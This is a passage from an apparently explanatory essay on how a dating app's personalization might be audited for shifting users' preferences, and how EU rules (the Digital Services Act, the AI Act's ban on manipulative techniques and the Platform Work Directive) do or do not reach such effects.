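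Surveying these 16,000 people twice at €10 per survey would cost €320,000. The lost matches might matter more to the app. If it has 150 equally large markets and makes a fifth fewer matches without personalization, running 20 of them without it would reduce the app's total matches by 2.7% during the first three months. Much of that loss would fall on users in those cities, and some might reasonably object to getting worse recommendations for a study.

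Three things could also distort the results. People who find a partner leave, so if personalization creates more couples, the users who remain will differ between the two groups of cities. The auditor would have to survey those who left as well. Answering questions about preferences might change them, so some users in each city should answer only at the end. An operator that knew which cities were under audit might run a gentler system there, so the auditor would need to confirm that the same version was running elsewhere.

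Privacy is harder to deal with, because few records are as sensitive as a list of whom someone wants. Hinge's help page *What is Your Type Lately* describes a feature that shows users which traits the app infers they are looking for. Saving that list every month would be an easy way to track changes in users' preferences, but the app bases it partly on likes they gave to people it had selected for them. Hinge also avoids inferring traits such as race, religion, age and body type. An audit that left out these traits too could miss some of the most important changes.

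Even a careful audit would measure only the effect of personalization, because users in the comparison cities would also be using a dating app, and its design would influence their preferences. The audit also couldn't distinguish tastes that users discovered from tastes they acquired. But it would provide a measured baseline for a penalty on preference shifts, which has so far been tried only in simulations. A clearinghouse could use the same audit design to compare batched offers with offers that arrive one at a time.

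### European law in December 2026

European law makes platforms explain their recommendations and bans some kinds of manipulation, but it doesn't specifically require a before-and-after measurement of users' preferences.

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, with exemptions for small companies. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can change them (Verfassungsblog, 2023). This is far less disclosure than the theorems assume. A user who knows that an app uses her filters and past likes still can't work out whom it should have shown her. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, except where consumer or data-protection law already covers the practice.

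Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their systems create, pay for independent audits and offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. An audit of preferences could use this version in its comparison cities. DSA Observatory's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* notes that the Act also provides for researchers' access to data. LinkedIn is large enough for these rules to apply. Hinge had about 23 million users worldwide in early 2024, well below the threshold.

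The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques has applied since February 2025 and has no size threshold. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four things are true:

- The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It materially distorts their behavior.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
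- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An AI system that showed false compatibility scores, as OkCupid did, would be using a deceptive technique, but a regulator would still have to show that a wasted evening was significant harm. A slow change in people's tastes would be even harder to bring under the ban, because every recommendation might be honest. The distortion need not be intended, since the ban also covers systems that merely have that effect. It's less clear when a technique that a learner found by trial and error counts as "purposefully" manipulative.

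The European Union has a separate law for platform workers such as drivers and couriers, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. Its chapter on algorithmic management requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions and have a person review significant ones. WageIndicator's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2024) adds that an automated system can't dismiss a worker.

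About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Most can't yet rely on the directive in full, because it binds companies only through national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing it into their laws, according to an EUobserver survey (reported in Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Some other countries, including Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia, had adopted parts of it. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labor laws.

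The directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. That would stop a company from estimating how tired or discouraged a driver is and timing a low offer to match. But a learning algorithm could still find, by trial and error, which sequence of offers leads drivers to accept lower pay, because it would need only the offers and the drivers' replies.
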